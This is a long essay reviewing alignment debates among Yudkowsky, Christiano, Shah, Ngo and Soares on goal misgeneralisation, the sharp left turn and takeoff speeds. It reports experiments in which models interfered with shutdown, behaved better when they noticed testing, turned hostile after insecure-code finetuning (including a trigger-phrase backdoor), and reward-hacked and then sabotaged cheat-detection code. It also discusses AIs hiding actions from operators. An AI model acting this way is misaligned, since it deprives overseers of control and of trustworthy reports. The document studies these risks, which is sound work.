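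At the end of the October conversation, Soares named two remaining cruxes, or points that could change a participant's overall view. The first was whether systems acquire a deep, general ability that quickly makes them dangerous, and whether people will build systems with that ability before safer ones have ended the period of greatest risk. The second was how easily politics or safer systems could end that period. Soares spent almost none of his effort on aligning shallow systems because he expected them neither to destroy the world nor to save it.

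### Evidence from language models

Yudkowsky's blender suggests that we can look for goals in later models by changing the circumstances and seeing whether a model still works towards the same result. The shutdown experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish provide some evidence of this kind. The models that interfered with the shutdown fit Yudkowsky's fourth step, since a model can't finish its task if someone turns it off.

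However, the rate of interference changed with the wording of the instructions. If a system were firmly set on finishing its task, its behavior should depend less on how people phrase a request. This fits Ngo's picture of models that can reason about a goal without persistently pursuing it, though the wording may also have changed how the models interpreted their task. Because the task was simple, the experiments cannot show whether a model would keep to one goal through a long project.

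The experiments on covert action are relevant to Alexander's question about stealing because the trained model behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested. It may therefore have learned partly to follow the rules and partly to avoid getting caught.

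## Whether trained goals hold up as capability grows

A model that follows rules partly to avoid getting caught may stop following them once nobody can catch it. Yudkowsky and Soares also worried about systems that were not trying to deceive anyone. They expected a system's abilities to carry over to new situations much further than the goals its trainers intended, so a system could behave well throughout training and then stop once it became much more capable. Christiano and Shah agreed that this could happen but did not think it was nearly certain.

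### The evolution analogy

MIRI's main example was human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, and over millions of years this produced the human brain. Yet people seldom set out to spread their genes. They want food, sex and friendship, which in their ancestors' surroundings usually led to surviving children. When people became intelligent enough to invent contraception, they used it to have sex without having children. Their abilities still worked far outside the conditions they evolved in, even taking them to the Moon, but their desires no longer led so reliably to reproduction.

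In 2018 Soares warned that gradient descent could produce an AGI with unintended goals in the same way. Yudkowsky told the interviewer Sam Harris that people have "hundreds of different little goals", none of which is the one that natural selection favoured. He expected the same of any general intelligence built with methods like those then in use. He said that getting such a system to put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe would already be 90% of the work of alignment, if not 99%.

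Christiano answered the analogy with natural selection in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He pointed out that nothing in natural selection was meant to make human goals hold up in new circumstances. Contraception did not exist, so selection could not distinguish people who wanted children from people who only wanted sex. A breeder who cared about the difference could have offered contraception to every generation and bred only from those who declined it. Similarly, AI developers can train a system on cases where the intended goal conflicts with other likely goals, or where the system seems to be unobserved. They can also try to find out what it is thinking and use this to design harder cases. Christiano concluded that the analogy shows the problem exists but gives little evidence of how difficult it is.

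Christiano's next reply was that before anyone builds a vastly superhuman AI, people will have a slightly less capable one, which they can use to oversee the training of its successor. Amplification was supposed to make the overseer smarter than the system in training. Christiano thought that even if amplification failed to do this, the overseer would be only a little less smart. He complained that Yudkowsky and Soares tended to assume a huge gap between the two.

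Christiano's remaining reply was to compare training with breeding animals for docility, which he considered an easier target than one precise goal. He returned to this comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), calling natural selection a relatively weak analogy for machine learning. He expected that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme, he thought it might break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

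A commenter who explained MIRI's position in 2018 conceded that Christiano's first point weakened the analogy. The commenter said people at MIRI and OpenAI agreed that some engineering work with no counterpart in evolution would produce a safe and useful AGI, but disagreed about what kind of work it was and how much of it people would need to do. The commenter thought the comparison with docility touched on deeper disagreements. Yudkowsky considered deference an unnatural trait for a mind that pursues goals, so he would not expect it to be easy to breed for either.

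The analogy remained central to MIRI's case. Yudkowsky and Soares used it again in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a response to the book, makes much the same objection as Christiano. Developers choose the text on which their models train, just as breeders choose the surroundings in which their animals grow up. Other critics deny that selection failed, since there are now billions of humans. A defender of the analogy replied that natural selection has no target population size, so one could equally call a population of a million a success because it is more than a thousand.

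### Shah's doubts about the default outcome

Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the problem on 6, 7 and 13 November 2021. Shah agreed that a plan powerful enough to change the world requires consequentialist reasoning and that people would build systems capable of it. But he thought there was a real chance that this reasoning would be aimed at a goal good enough to avoid catastrophe, even without much alignment work. He also expected partial safety measures to raise the level of intelligence at which a failure would be fatal, perhaps above the level needed for a pivotal act, and he expected developers to coordinate to some extent to avoid the riskiest projects.

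As a concrete example, they imagined a much larger successor to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games without being given the rules. Developers train the successor on video games, text, images, computer puzzles and simple robot tasks. Then they show it tweets and emails, and people rate its replies. The system can't yet manipulate the people who rate it, so most of their ratings are accurate. Later, when it is far more capable, someone asks it to design microscopic machines.

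Yudkowsky thought this request was too different from anything in the training, because both the options and the system's own thoughts would be new. He expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". Shah saw no particular reason to expect the system to be safe and no strong reason to expect it to be unsafe. He thought the idea of what people want might be natural enough for the system to learn from the harmless cases alone.

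Yudkowsky had told Ngo that a system trained to drive red cars would be able to drive blue ones too. Shah also used this example against him, suggesting that good behaviour learned from emails might likewise extend beyond emails. Yudkowsky accepted that things can generalise a long way, as human abilities did, but he claimed that deference, unlike problem-solving, would not generalise.

On the 13th, Yudkowsky argued that a system like MuZero would remove people because they are in the way, just as it would stomp on a Goomba, one of the walking mushrooms in *Super Mario Bros.* Shah agreed that this would follow if the system had a bad goal. But he wanted to know why it would have one, and found that Yudkowsky's answers often assumed that it did. Shah could list arguments for this himself: only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good, small errors in the feedback might be fatal, many bad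 goals fit even good feedback, and humanity, the one known example, did not adopt the goal that selection favoured. He understood these arguments but was not convinced by them.

### Why wrong goals might survive where wrong beliefs do not

On 7 November, Soares argued that the difference arises because the problems an AI has to solve require ways of thinking that work in many fields, so training repeatedly rewards them. For example, a system that is bad at arithmetic will do worse at engineering, accounting and planning a journey. He argued that these problems do not require the values people want the AI to have in the same way. Shah replied that internet text contains a good deal about human values, and that training on human feedback is not very far from training on values.

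Yudkowsky stated the contrast more directly in his June 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. A false belief leads to bad predictions, and reality "hits back". But a goal that fits the training objective in every case the system has met brings no such correction, however badly the two diverge elsewhere. If a system wrongly believes that a bridge can carry ten tonnes, the bridge will collapse under that load whatever the system wants. The system can learn from the collapse that its belief was false, but not that it is mistaken to want its engineers' approval more than safe bridges.

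One reader objected that developers can choose what training corrects. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, the reader argued, training will correct the system as much for bad conduct as for bad predictions. This is a fair reply wherever people can produce suitable examples and judge them. Yudkowsky thought they could not do this for the most dangerous tasks. He told Shah that the first design from a superintelligent system might kill the people who were supposed to rate it. Even if they survived, they might have no good designs to reward, or be unable to tell good designs from bad ones.

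Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer on 21 February 2022, because he was unhappy that the log of his conversation with Shah ended with the question open. Part of it restated the evolution analogy in general terms, and the rest concerned the raters. People make systematic errors, so their ratings measure what seems good to them rather than what is good. Suppose they rate plans for a hospital from 0 to 10. The best honest plan deserves and gets an 8, while another plan deserves a 2 but gets a 10 because its summary is misleading. A weak system cannot write such a summary, so it proposes the honest plan whether it has learned to pursue good hospitals or high ratings. A stronger system that pursues high ratings will propose the misleading plan, which is consistent with its training because that plan does score higher. Yudkowsky concluded that even a system that had learned the training objective perfectly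 would be deadly.

Shah had already suggested two ways around this. An AGI would know the relevant human concepts from its earlier training on text, so gradient descent might connect its goals to the right ones. A person with an AI assistant could also supervise the system, and the pair might be smarter than the system. Yudkowsky did not think the scheme Shah described, a form of debate between text-based models, would work. He expected it to fail at serious engineering before the question of its safety arose.

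Yudkowsky also described how a system's interests could agree with ours at first and diverge later. His example was an assistant of the kind Carey studied, which learns people's values by watching them. While it is weak, it will grab the hand of someone about to fall off a cliff, because its best guess is that this fits the right values. Once it is powerful, it has far more options, and the one that best fits its estimate of those values may be worthless to people. He compared this to human eating, which was healthy before ice cream existed.

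By the end, Shah could usually agree that a guarantee of safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky raised, but he could not see why failing to solve one of them meant almost certain death. He considered most of the cases they discussed "not overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe". Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to rockets. When an engineer is wrong about a rocket, it seldom does better than expected, because the strains and temperatures are large compared with what the materials can withstand. The comparison gives a good reason to expect bad surprises when a powerful system has the wrong goal, but Shah's question was how likely training was to give it the wrong goal.

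### The sharp left turn

In mid-2022, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* named this prediction the "sharp left turn". It describes a point at which systems start to work really well in areas far beyond their training, including areas that let them reshape the world as humans can and chimpanzees cannot. Soares expected their alignment to fail to generalise along with their abilities. In a follow-up post, he added that the turn would probably break many of the alignment properties a system already had. Researchers might therefore confirm that a method works on every system they have, yet find that it fails when they need it most.

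One argument for the prediction is that intelligence has a simpler structure than good behaviour. If a few general principles make a mind good at almost everything, training is likely to find them, but there may be no comparable principles for doing what people want. Another argument is that mistakes in training can teach a system the wrong lesson. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* points out that the training environment is never quite what its designers think. Some labels are wrong, and a system can find strategies nobody thought of. General ability usually improves the system's score despite these faults, but good intentions may not, because a system that exploits a wrong label scores higher than one that does what the designers meant. On this account, a system may exploit such faults even though it understands what its supervisors want.

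Critics answer that alignment might generalise further than ability. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, presents their argument that a system firmly motivated to be obedient can apply that motivation in a very wide range of situations, including many in which it has no special skill. For example, an assistant can understand that its employer wants honest accounts before it is any good at accounting. Pessimists ask whether the system really is motivated to be obedient, or by something else that led to obedience in training. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people keep watching and correcting a system as it learns, they can go on shaping its motives, but they cannot do this if it learns mostly by itself. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

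Developers may also need less than the prediction suggests. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives have to hold up in the situations it actually meets that give it an opportunity to go rogue, not in every imaginable one. However, the essay grants that developers would still have to get this right the first time safety depended on it. Soares said himself that his statement of the sharp left turn was a summary and not a full argument, so most of the support for it comes from the evolution analogy and the contrast between goals and beliefs.

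### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The participants in 2021 had few experiments to draw on. Yudkowsky hoped one might come from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that was training a classifier to recognise violence in text from a language model. He wanted to see what the classifier had learned in place of the real concept.

The best-known early demonstration came from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a small agent to play CoinRun, a simple game where the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, so its ability had carried over to the new levels but the intended goal had not.

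They found similar results in other games. One agent received a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. When there were more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

These experiments showed that the failure MIRI had described, until then mostly theoretical, could occur in a real network. But nothing in the original levels distinguished the coin from its location, so training did little to favor pursuing the coin itself. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. Christiano had recommended the same remedy in 2018. It works if the designers think of the ambiguity in advance, which is easy with a coin and much harder with a system that can find options they have never considered.

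### Bad training that spreads

Later experiments with language models showed another way training can go wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with code containing security holes and did not mention them. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, the group reported such answers in up to 50% of cases for some models.

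Models trained on the same code did not become broadly hostile when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself. The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It gave hostile answers mainly when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase could easily have missed the problem.

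MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same kind of spread in conditions closer to ordinary development. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks the company had used. The model learned to cheat, and also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with imaginary criminals. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Further training with human feedback on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with software tools.

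Some remedies worked well. The Anthropic researchers changed one line of the model's instructions during training to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Preventing the cheating and using more varied examples in the safety training also worked well. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training a broadly misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples repaired it. They also found that a pattern of activity inside the network, which they associated with a "toxic persona", strongly influenced whether the model behaved badly.

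MIRI can point out that these experiments produced hostility and sabotage that the developers did not ask for. The model that behaved well in chats behaved badly at longer tasks, so testing it on one kind of task gave poor evidence about the other. This is a small version of the failure Yudkowsky described to Shah, in which people train a system on harmless messages and then rely on it for something else.

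But the spread also followed an understandable pattern. The models seem to have learned from their examples what sort of character they were supposed to be and then applied it widely. This fits Shah's suggestion that gradient descent can connect a system's behaviour to concepts it already has from human text. A few hundred good examples also changed behaviour far beyond those examples, which is the kind of generalisation Christiano needs. All of these models, though, were about as capable in testing as in training, and people could still recognise what they were doing wrong. Soares's prediction is about a system that has become far more capable since people last corrected it.

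## Whether progress would be gradual or sudden

Soares's prediction assumes that a system's abilities can grow far beyond what they were when people last had a chance to correct it. How likely this is depends partly on whether takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is gradual or sudden. If weaker systems resemble the dangerous ones and arrive years earlier, researchers can test their methods on the weaker ones first, which greatly helps prosaic alignment. If the dangerous abilities appear suddenly, researchers may learn little from earlier systems.

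The essay *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that a gradual takeoff might be safer because it gives people a chance to experiment, but it also gives a reason to doubt this. People may well halt a project that has one obviously dangerous step, such as setting off a bomb, but when the danger grows slowly, researchers may take each small step without considering it carefully.

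Yudkowsky had argued for a sudden takeoff since 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, and his position came to seem less relevant because machine learning advanced much faster than uploading. Christiano then became the main defender of the gradual view with his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds".

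### Christiano's definition and argument

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano was therefore predicting several years of extraordinary growth before growth became even faster.

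The word "slow" is misleading because Christiano expected the takeoff to last only a few years. AI Impacts notes that in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. Christiano's takeoff is moderate by that standard, and he thought people could easily fail to deal with it unless they prepared in advance.

Christiano's basic argument was that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as a better one. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that transformed the world without taking it over. That developer would have made enormous profits in the intervening six months. Christiano thought this pattern had usually held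 in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He argued that a system that is mediocre at this will come before one that is great at it. When he and Yudkowsky discussed the essay in September 2021, he described a point at which AI makes the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. If that first doubling took a year, the next might take six months and the one after that three. If the times kept halving, the entire series would be over within two years. This is very fast, but it would give people some warning. Christiano asked why AI should overtake human researchers only when it could double its own ability in ten seconds, and not when it was improving itself about as fast as they could improve it.

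### The trouble with measuring by output

Some people objected to the economic definition. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could develop steadily for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy. In that case, output would barely change until AI was close to transforming everything.

A reply to that post considers a case in which AI can do anything people can, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was only a little over 1, so the total had already risen from about 101 to 200. With even a little human growth, that is a full doubling in four years, and the takeoff counts as slow.

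Whether a takeoff counts as fast depends on how quickly AI output grows. If it grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins after the total has risen by only 12.5%. The takeoff then counts as fast, even though AI output grew at a steady rate. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* likewise argues that people should use this definition with caution, if at all. Yudkowsky found the interest in output alien and suspected that it hid some important disagreement, since nobody was mainly worried about the size of the economy.

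### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at around 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. His main example of sudden progress was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He thought chimpanzees had at least 95% of the machinery in a human brain, yet they have less than 10% of our effect on the world.

Christiano considered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a sudden takeoff, but still a weak one. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or engineering, so it is not surprising that they are bad at both, whereas AI developers want useful systems. An AI with a chimpanzee's level of general intelligence, but built to be useful, would be very different from a chimpanzee. Christiano thought it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else in 2018.

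Yudkowsky replied that the example is evidence about intelligence, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it added few between chimpanzees and humans. If those few genes brought so many abilities at once, a small change in design can greatly change what a mind can do. He allowed that AI might reach some abilities by a different route, because gradient descent, unlike evolution, could learn many shallow patterns from large amounts of data. But he saw no reason to assume that this route would double the economy before someone found the human one.

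*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply about chimpanzees and calls the arguments on this point speculative. Working through them moved its writer only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky also thought that smooth progress in a technology could produce sudden effects. In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, 1,000 neutrons will have almost all disappeared after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, they will have become about 22 million. Self-improvement might work like this, with little happening until each improvement a system makes leads, on average, to slightly more than one further improvement.

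Another of his thresholds concerned deception. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but one that was very certain it could hide everything could act. Its behaviour might therefore change suddenly even if its ability to hide improved gradually.

Regulation might keep AI's effects from showing in the economy in the meantime. Yudkowsky said that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that nearly all the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would make little difference. Better aeroplanes and houses would face similar obstacles. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment left plenty of room for growth, and that it was unlikely that every country would refuse to build them.

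### Crowded fields and neglected ones

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where new technology comes from. Christiano thought it was hard to get far ahead in a field where many people were already trying. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo as a break in the trend, but Christiano attributed its success to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the previous records, and even so he thought the jump was worth only a few years of ordinary progress. He expected that by the time of AGI, a newcomer would be competing with an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars.

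Yudkowsky agreed that it is hard to surprise a crowded industry, but did not agree that AGI would come from one. The Wright brothers received almost none of the money spent on better ways to travel, and the first atomic pile was a strange prototype at the edge of military research. He thought AGI might likewise begin in a neglected corner of a rich industry. On his reading, Christiano's view ruled out a world where somebody spent $1 billion on the path to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought this could be ruled out only if investors knew in advance which path was right. He could imagine a world where they did, and expected everyone to die there too, but he said it was unlike most of the history of technology.

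In a later discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI questioned how far general facts about innovation could settle whether progress would be gradual or sudden. Researchers might be able to find an algorithm, different from current ones, that can reason about science as well as a person without enormous computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists, he argued, does not depend on how much most innovations have achieved.

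### What each side predicted in 2021

Christiano tried hard to get predictions that would distinguish the two views. He complained that Yudkowsky often described people with views like Christiano's as proved wrong by events, and said that such a claim required a forecast made in advance. Yudkowsky answered that his more confident beliefs were about what happens after AI becomes very powerful, and that the years before were hard to predict.

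One example Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed was Codex, OpenAI's then-new system for writing computer code. Christiano thought it was still close to useless. He guessed that its value would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

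| Possible event before AGI | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of dollars invested in AI, with revenue probably in the trillions too | Expected | "Pretty darn prohibited" |
| World output grows by 10% in a year | Very likely | Hard to achieve, but possible; if AI were clearly the cause, it would look like Christiano's forecast coming true |
| AI is a big deal by 2031, but nobody has built AGI | Compatible with his view | Mildly surprising |
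| A prototype ends the world although nothing similar had earned much money | Very surprising | Possible, and more likely if AGI comes soon |

Christiano and Yudkowsky differ most clearly on the first row. Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on research into computer hardware, and he expected this spending to rise to trillions. Google made up about 1% of the American economy, and he imagined that it and its peers would reach 10% to 20%. Yudkowsky did not expect AI to earn a trillion dollars, but he could picture it happening if AI found a market that regulators could not close, as Bitcoin had.

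Steadily better products and rising sales fit Christiano's forecast but were weak evidence against Yudkowsky's. When asked what he might see in ten years without AGI, Yudkowsky listed self-driving cars, a much better Codex, and a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry. Only much larger revenues, or a visible effect on the whole economy, would have contradicted his forecast. His forecast was also hard to bet on, because the event that would confirm it was the end of the world.

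Yudkowsky did not dispute some of Christiano's predictions, such as that the chip designer Nvidia would lose its large profit margin as competitors caught up. Christiano had already lost a similar bet over the previous year, when he moved money from Nvidia into other semiconductor companies, which rose by 50% while Nvidia rose by 70%. He said the loss made him like the bet even more for the following year.

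### EfficientZero

The most specific test came up that autumn, when Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed EfficientZero in their last conversation. The program learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky began the conversation by posting a graph of AI results that he called "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view. He later wrote that EfficientZero, if the claims about it were true, seemed to falsify that view outright. It improved on DeepMind's MuZero, which he regarded as the leading model for how people might approach AGI.

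The size of the improvement was unclear at first. A version of MuZero that reused past frames had trained on 200 million frames, 2,000 times as many as EfficientZero, but had also reached a higher level of play. EfficientZero's scores were about 2.7 or 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought scores were a poor measure and wanted to know how many frames the older programs would need to match EfficientZero. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the version of MuZero that reused frames would need about four times as many.

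Christiano accepted that a fourfold improvement was possible, though he suspected the true figure was higher. He guessed that progress on this test over the last three years had been fourfold, then twofold, then fourfold again, which did not break the trend. A small academic group had held the record with a program called SPR, which learned to predict the game better than MuZero did; MuZero had never held the record. EfficientZero combined this kind of prediction with MuZero's method of searching through possible moves. Christiano thought that most academics would have expected the combination to work, but that few had taken the trouble to build it.

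Christiano said he would be more surprised to learn that DeepMind had made a serious effort to do the same thing and failed. In that case, he would have given another project of similar size only a 10% to 20% chance of success. Beth Barnes asked a friend at DeepMind, who said the company had tried the idea before it was concerned with learning from little data, seen no benefit, and ignored the idea for a while. DeepMind turned out to have a very similar result that it had not yet published, and Christiano found the episode boring.

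Before Barnes reported this, Yudkowsky had asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming from mainstream research rather than a strange corner of it. Christiano agreed that it did. He thought anything close to transformative AI would have at least a thousand times as much effort behind it as this Atari test. It would seriously challenge his view if a big application of AI came from a clever idea in a field few people worked on, for example if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial for robots.

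Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was confused by the exchange because he had thought Yudkowsky was claiming at least a tenfold improvement. He asked why Yudkowsky had not withdrawn the claim once people were discussing a fourfold one. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his own fault. He said he had first believed the improvement was between tenfold and a hundredfold, and should have made clear that Branwen's estimate was less of a direct falsification. He was not yet sure the estimate was right.

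He added that the world was more likely to end because of an innovation that made some step possible for the first time than because of a large gain in efficiency. In the story he was drafting, Google publishes a technique that looks like a 20% improvement, and another project uses it to get a system to keep learning while it acts, which had not worked before. This is the kind of threshold he had described in September, and it makes his view harder to test because a graph of efficiency would show nothing unusual beforehand.

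### Cheetahs and robot designers

The same conversation also turned to human evolution, which brought the two closer to the source of their disagreement. Yudkowsky imagined an investor who wants faster cheetahs and can copy the tricks of other species. The investor would envy falcons, not early humans, who were poor runners. Humans became faster than cheetahs only when they had enough general intelligence to build vehicles, and by then they already dominated the planet. He thought companies might similarly invest heavily in profitable robots and ignore the line of research that led to AGI, because early general systems would make bad robots.

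Christiano thought the analogy left out the most important step. Natural selection improved cheetahs, and humans did not take over its job until very late. In AI, human engineers improve the robots, and a general system could start doing their work before it could take over the world. He cared whether the gap would be an hour or two years. He expected a mediocre general AI to be spectacularly valuable for speeding up research, especially AI research, and so to attract huge investment years in advance.

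Yudkowsky thought that an AI replacing people at designing better robots sounded like a sign that the world was about to end or had already ended. He had said much the same in September about AI doing all of the research on AI. The dispute about takeoff may depend most on whether AI can do a large part of the research for years without becoming uncontrollable. If it can, Christiano's gradual acceleration follows fairly naturally, but if the ability to do that work is already the dangerous ability, the gradual period never happens.

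### How much the disagreement mattered

Some readers wondered why Christiano and Yudkowsky spent so much time on this question. One wrote that they basically agreed that developers needed to be much more careful, and seemed to differ only about what the world would look like shortly before the end. He could not see what Christiano would do differently if he adopted Yudkowsky's view. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also predicts that settling the question would change safety work relatively little, because even the takeoff Christiano expects is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

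If progress is sudden, as Yudkowsky expected, people have to foresee more of the problems because they won't have long to practice on weak versions of AGI. Small groups matter more because one of them might build AGI first, and keeping discoveries secret matters more too. If progress is gradual, as Christiano expected, researchers can rely more on trends and experiments, and can expect visible warnings to bring more people into the field.

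The disagreement was also one of degree, since Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff at about 70%. He later stressed that he was predicting that AI capabilities would grow smoothly, not that the risk would emerge smoothly.

Observers still disagree about whether more recent progress points to a slow or a fast takeoff. One commentator took it as the early stage of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Another thought it made a fast takeoff more likely by the same definition, because if superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker systems will not be in use long enough to double the economy first.

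## Reasoning from theory versus extrapolating trends

Christiano and Yudkowsky could disagree about which of them a result such as EfficientZero's supported, partly because they reasoned about the future differently. Yudkowsky usually started from a general account of intelligence and optimisation and worked out what it implied for AGI. Christiano and Cotra relied more on measured quantities, such as the computing power used to train the largest AI systems, and assumed that a steady trend would continue unless they had a good reason to expect a break.

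### Yudkowsky's case for theory

Yudkowsky thought people could trust a trend only while its causes stayed the same. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he recalls questioning the futurist Ray Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain in 2023 and computers to keep improving on the same curve for decades afterwards. Yudkowsky pointed out that chips improve because human engineers design better ones. If machines could do this work and think thousands of times faster than they did, he saw no reason for the old curve to hold. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AIs would keep the curve going.

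A general principle can also rule out many designs at once. Suppose an inventor shows a physicist a wheel with weights on hinged arms and claims that it will drive a mill forever without fuel. She knows from the conservation of energy that it won't, without calculating the force on each arm. If he adds magnets, the same principle still applies. Yudkowsky thought he could judge many alignment proposals this way. If someone proposed to get powerful plans from an AI without the dangers of consequentialist cognition, he expected the proposal to fail even before he had found the flaw.

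Yudkowsky also distrusted forecasts that rely on a reference class, a set of past cases judged similar to the new one. Someone who compares AGI to a single human brain may conclude that it needs about 10¹³ operations per second, which once suggested that it would arrive around 2010. Someone who compares it to the evolution of brains may conclude that creating it takes about 10⁴³ operations, which suggested that it was nowhere near. Yudkowsky thought that engineers building an AGI were too unlike evolution for either comparison to be useful.

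He thought people can foresee only a few things about the distant future, including that AGI will eventually arrive but not when, so he did not claim that theory could predict the date.

### What Ngo wanted from a theory

Ngo challenged this way of reasoning on 14 September 2021, in a discussion with Yudkowsky about how AI gains new abilities. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had emphasised AI that improves itself, but by 2021 AI had gained many abilities without improving itself. Ngo took this as a sign that the idea was messier to apply than Yudkowsky had expected. Yudkowsky thought that his argument had been correct but about a different subject, and that Hanson's position had failed for a more ordinary reason before self-improvement became relevant.

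Ngo wanted to see predictions made in advance. He argued that a deep and fundamental theory should have applications nobody had thought of when it was first proposed. Newton's theory of gravity is the standard example, because astronomers used it to work out where to look for Neptune.

Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong standard for expected utility theory. He compared the theory to probability theory and arithmetic, which people don't judge by whether they lead to discoveries such as a new planet. He thought the useful question was whether a particular system resembles the abstraction closely enough for the mathematics to apply. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had not shown this for AGI. Similarly, the equations of fluid dynamics are correct, but the fact that money "flows" through an economy does not mean they can predict a recession.

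Wentworth offered a prediction of the kind Ngo wanted. A bacterium can often turn one substance into another and back. Doing both at once wastes energy, so the theory predicts that the bacterium will suppress one of the reactions. More generally, it should be possible to assign each substance a value such that the bacterium suppresses reactions whose products are worth less than their ingredients. If biologists found an exception, Wentworth would expect the apparent waste to serve some purpose they had missed, and he would count it heavily against the theory if it served none. Ngo welcomed the example and thought collecting more like it was one of the best ways to narrow the disagreement. Even if the prediction is right, it concerns an organism that evolution has selected for efficiency over billions of years, while Ngo's doubt was about systems that people train.

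Ngo also worried that such a theory could fit almost any outcome. For example, a theorist might call AGI the next stage of capitalism. If a critic objects that AGI might kill everyone and end all competition, the theorist can answer that capitalism was always destructive. Someone with good judgement may know when an analogy goes too far, and Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions. But most people cannot acquire those intuitions, so they need other evidence that the intuitions are reliable.

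One reader thought Ngo was looking for a shortcut, and that a critic has to name a feature of AGI that makes the theory inapplicable and show why it matters. Ngo answered that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. He pointed out that people have proposed deep links between AGI and capitalism, symbolic logic, and ethics, and argued that we shouldn't accept every such link by default just because no critic has refuted it.

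### The case for trends

Christiano claimed that giant jumps are rare in crowded fields. He told Yudkowsky that this was typically but not always true, and that he expected it to hold for transformative AI.

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman supported Christiano with data from AI Impacts, which had searched the history of technology for big jumps. Nuclear weapons were an extreme case, and the country that developed them was also the world's biggest spender. Software progress had been fairly continuous where people could measure it, for example by game ratings or errors on a standard test.

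Since the rule allows exceptions, a single surprise does little to refute it. Suppose ten new AI results are due. Christiano gives each a 10% chance of being a big jump, and Yudkowsky gives each 20%. If one of them is a jump, it doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Each of the nine ordinary results multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9, so the overall change is

2 × (0.8/0.9)⁹ ≈ 0.69.

Christiano comes out slightly ahead, although the result everyone remembers favoured Yudkowsky.

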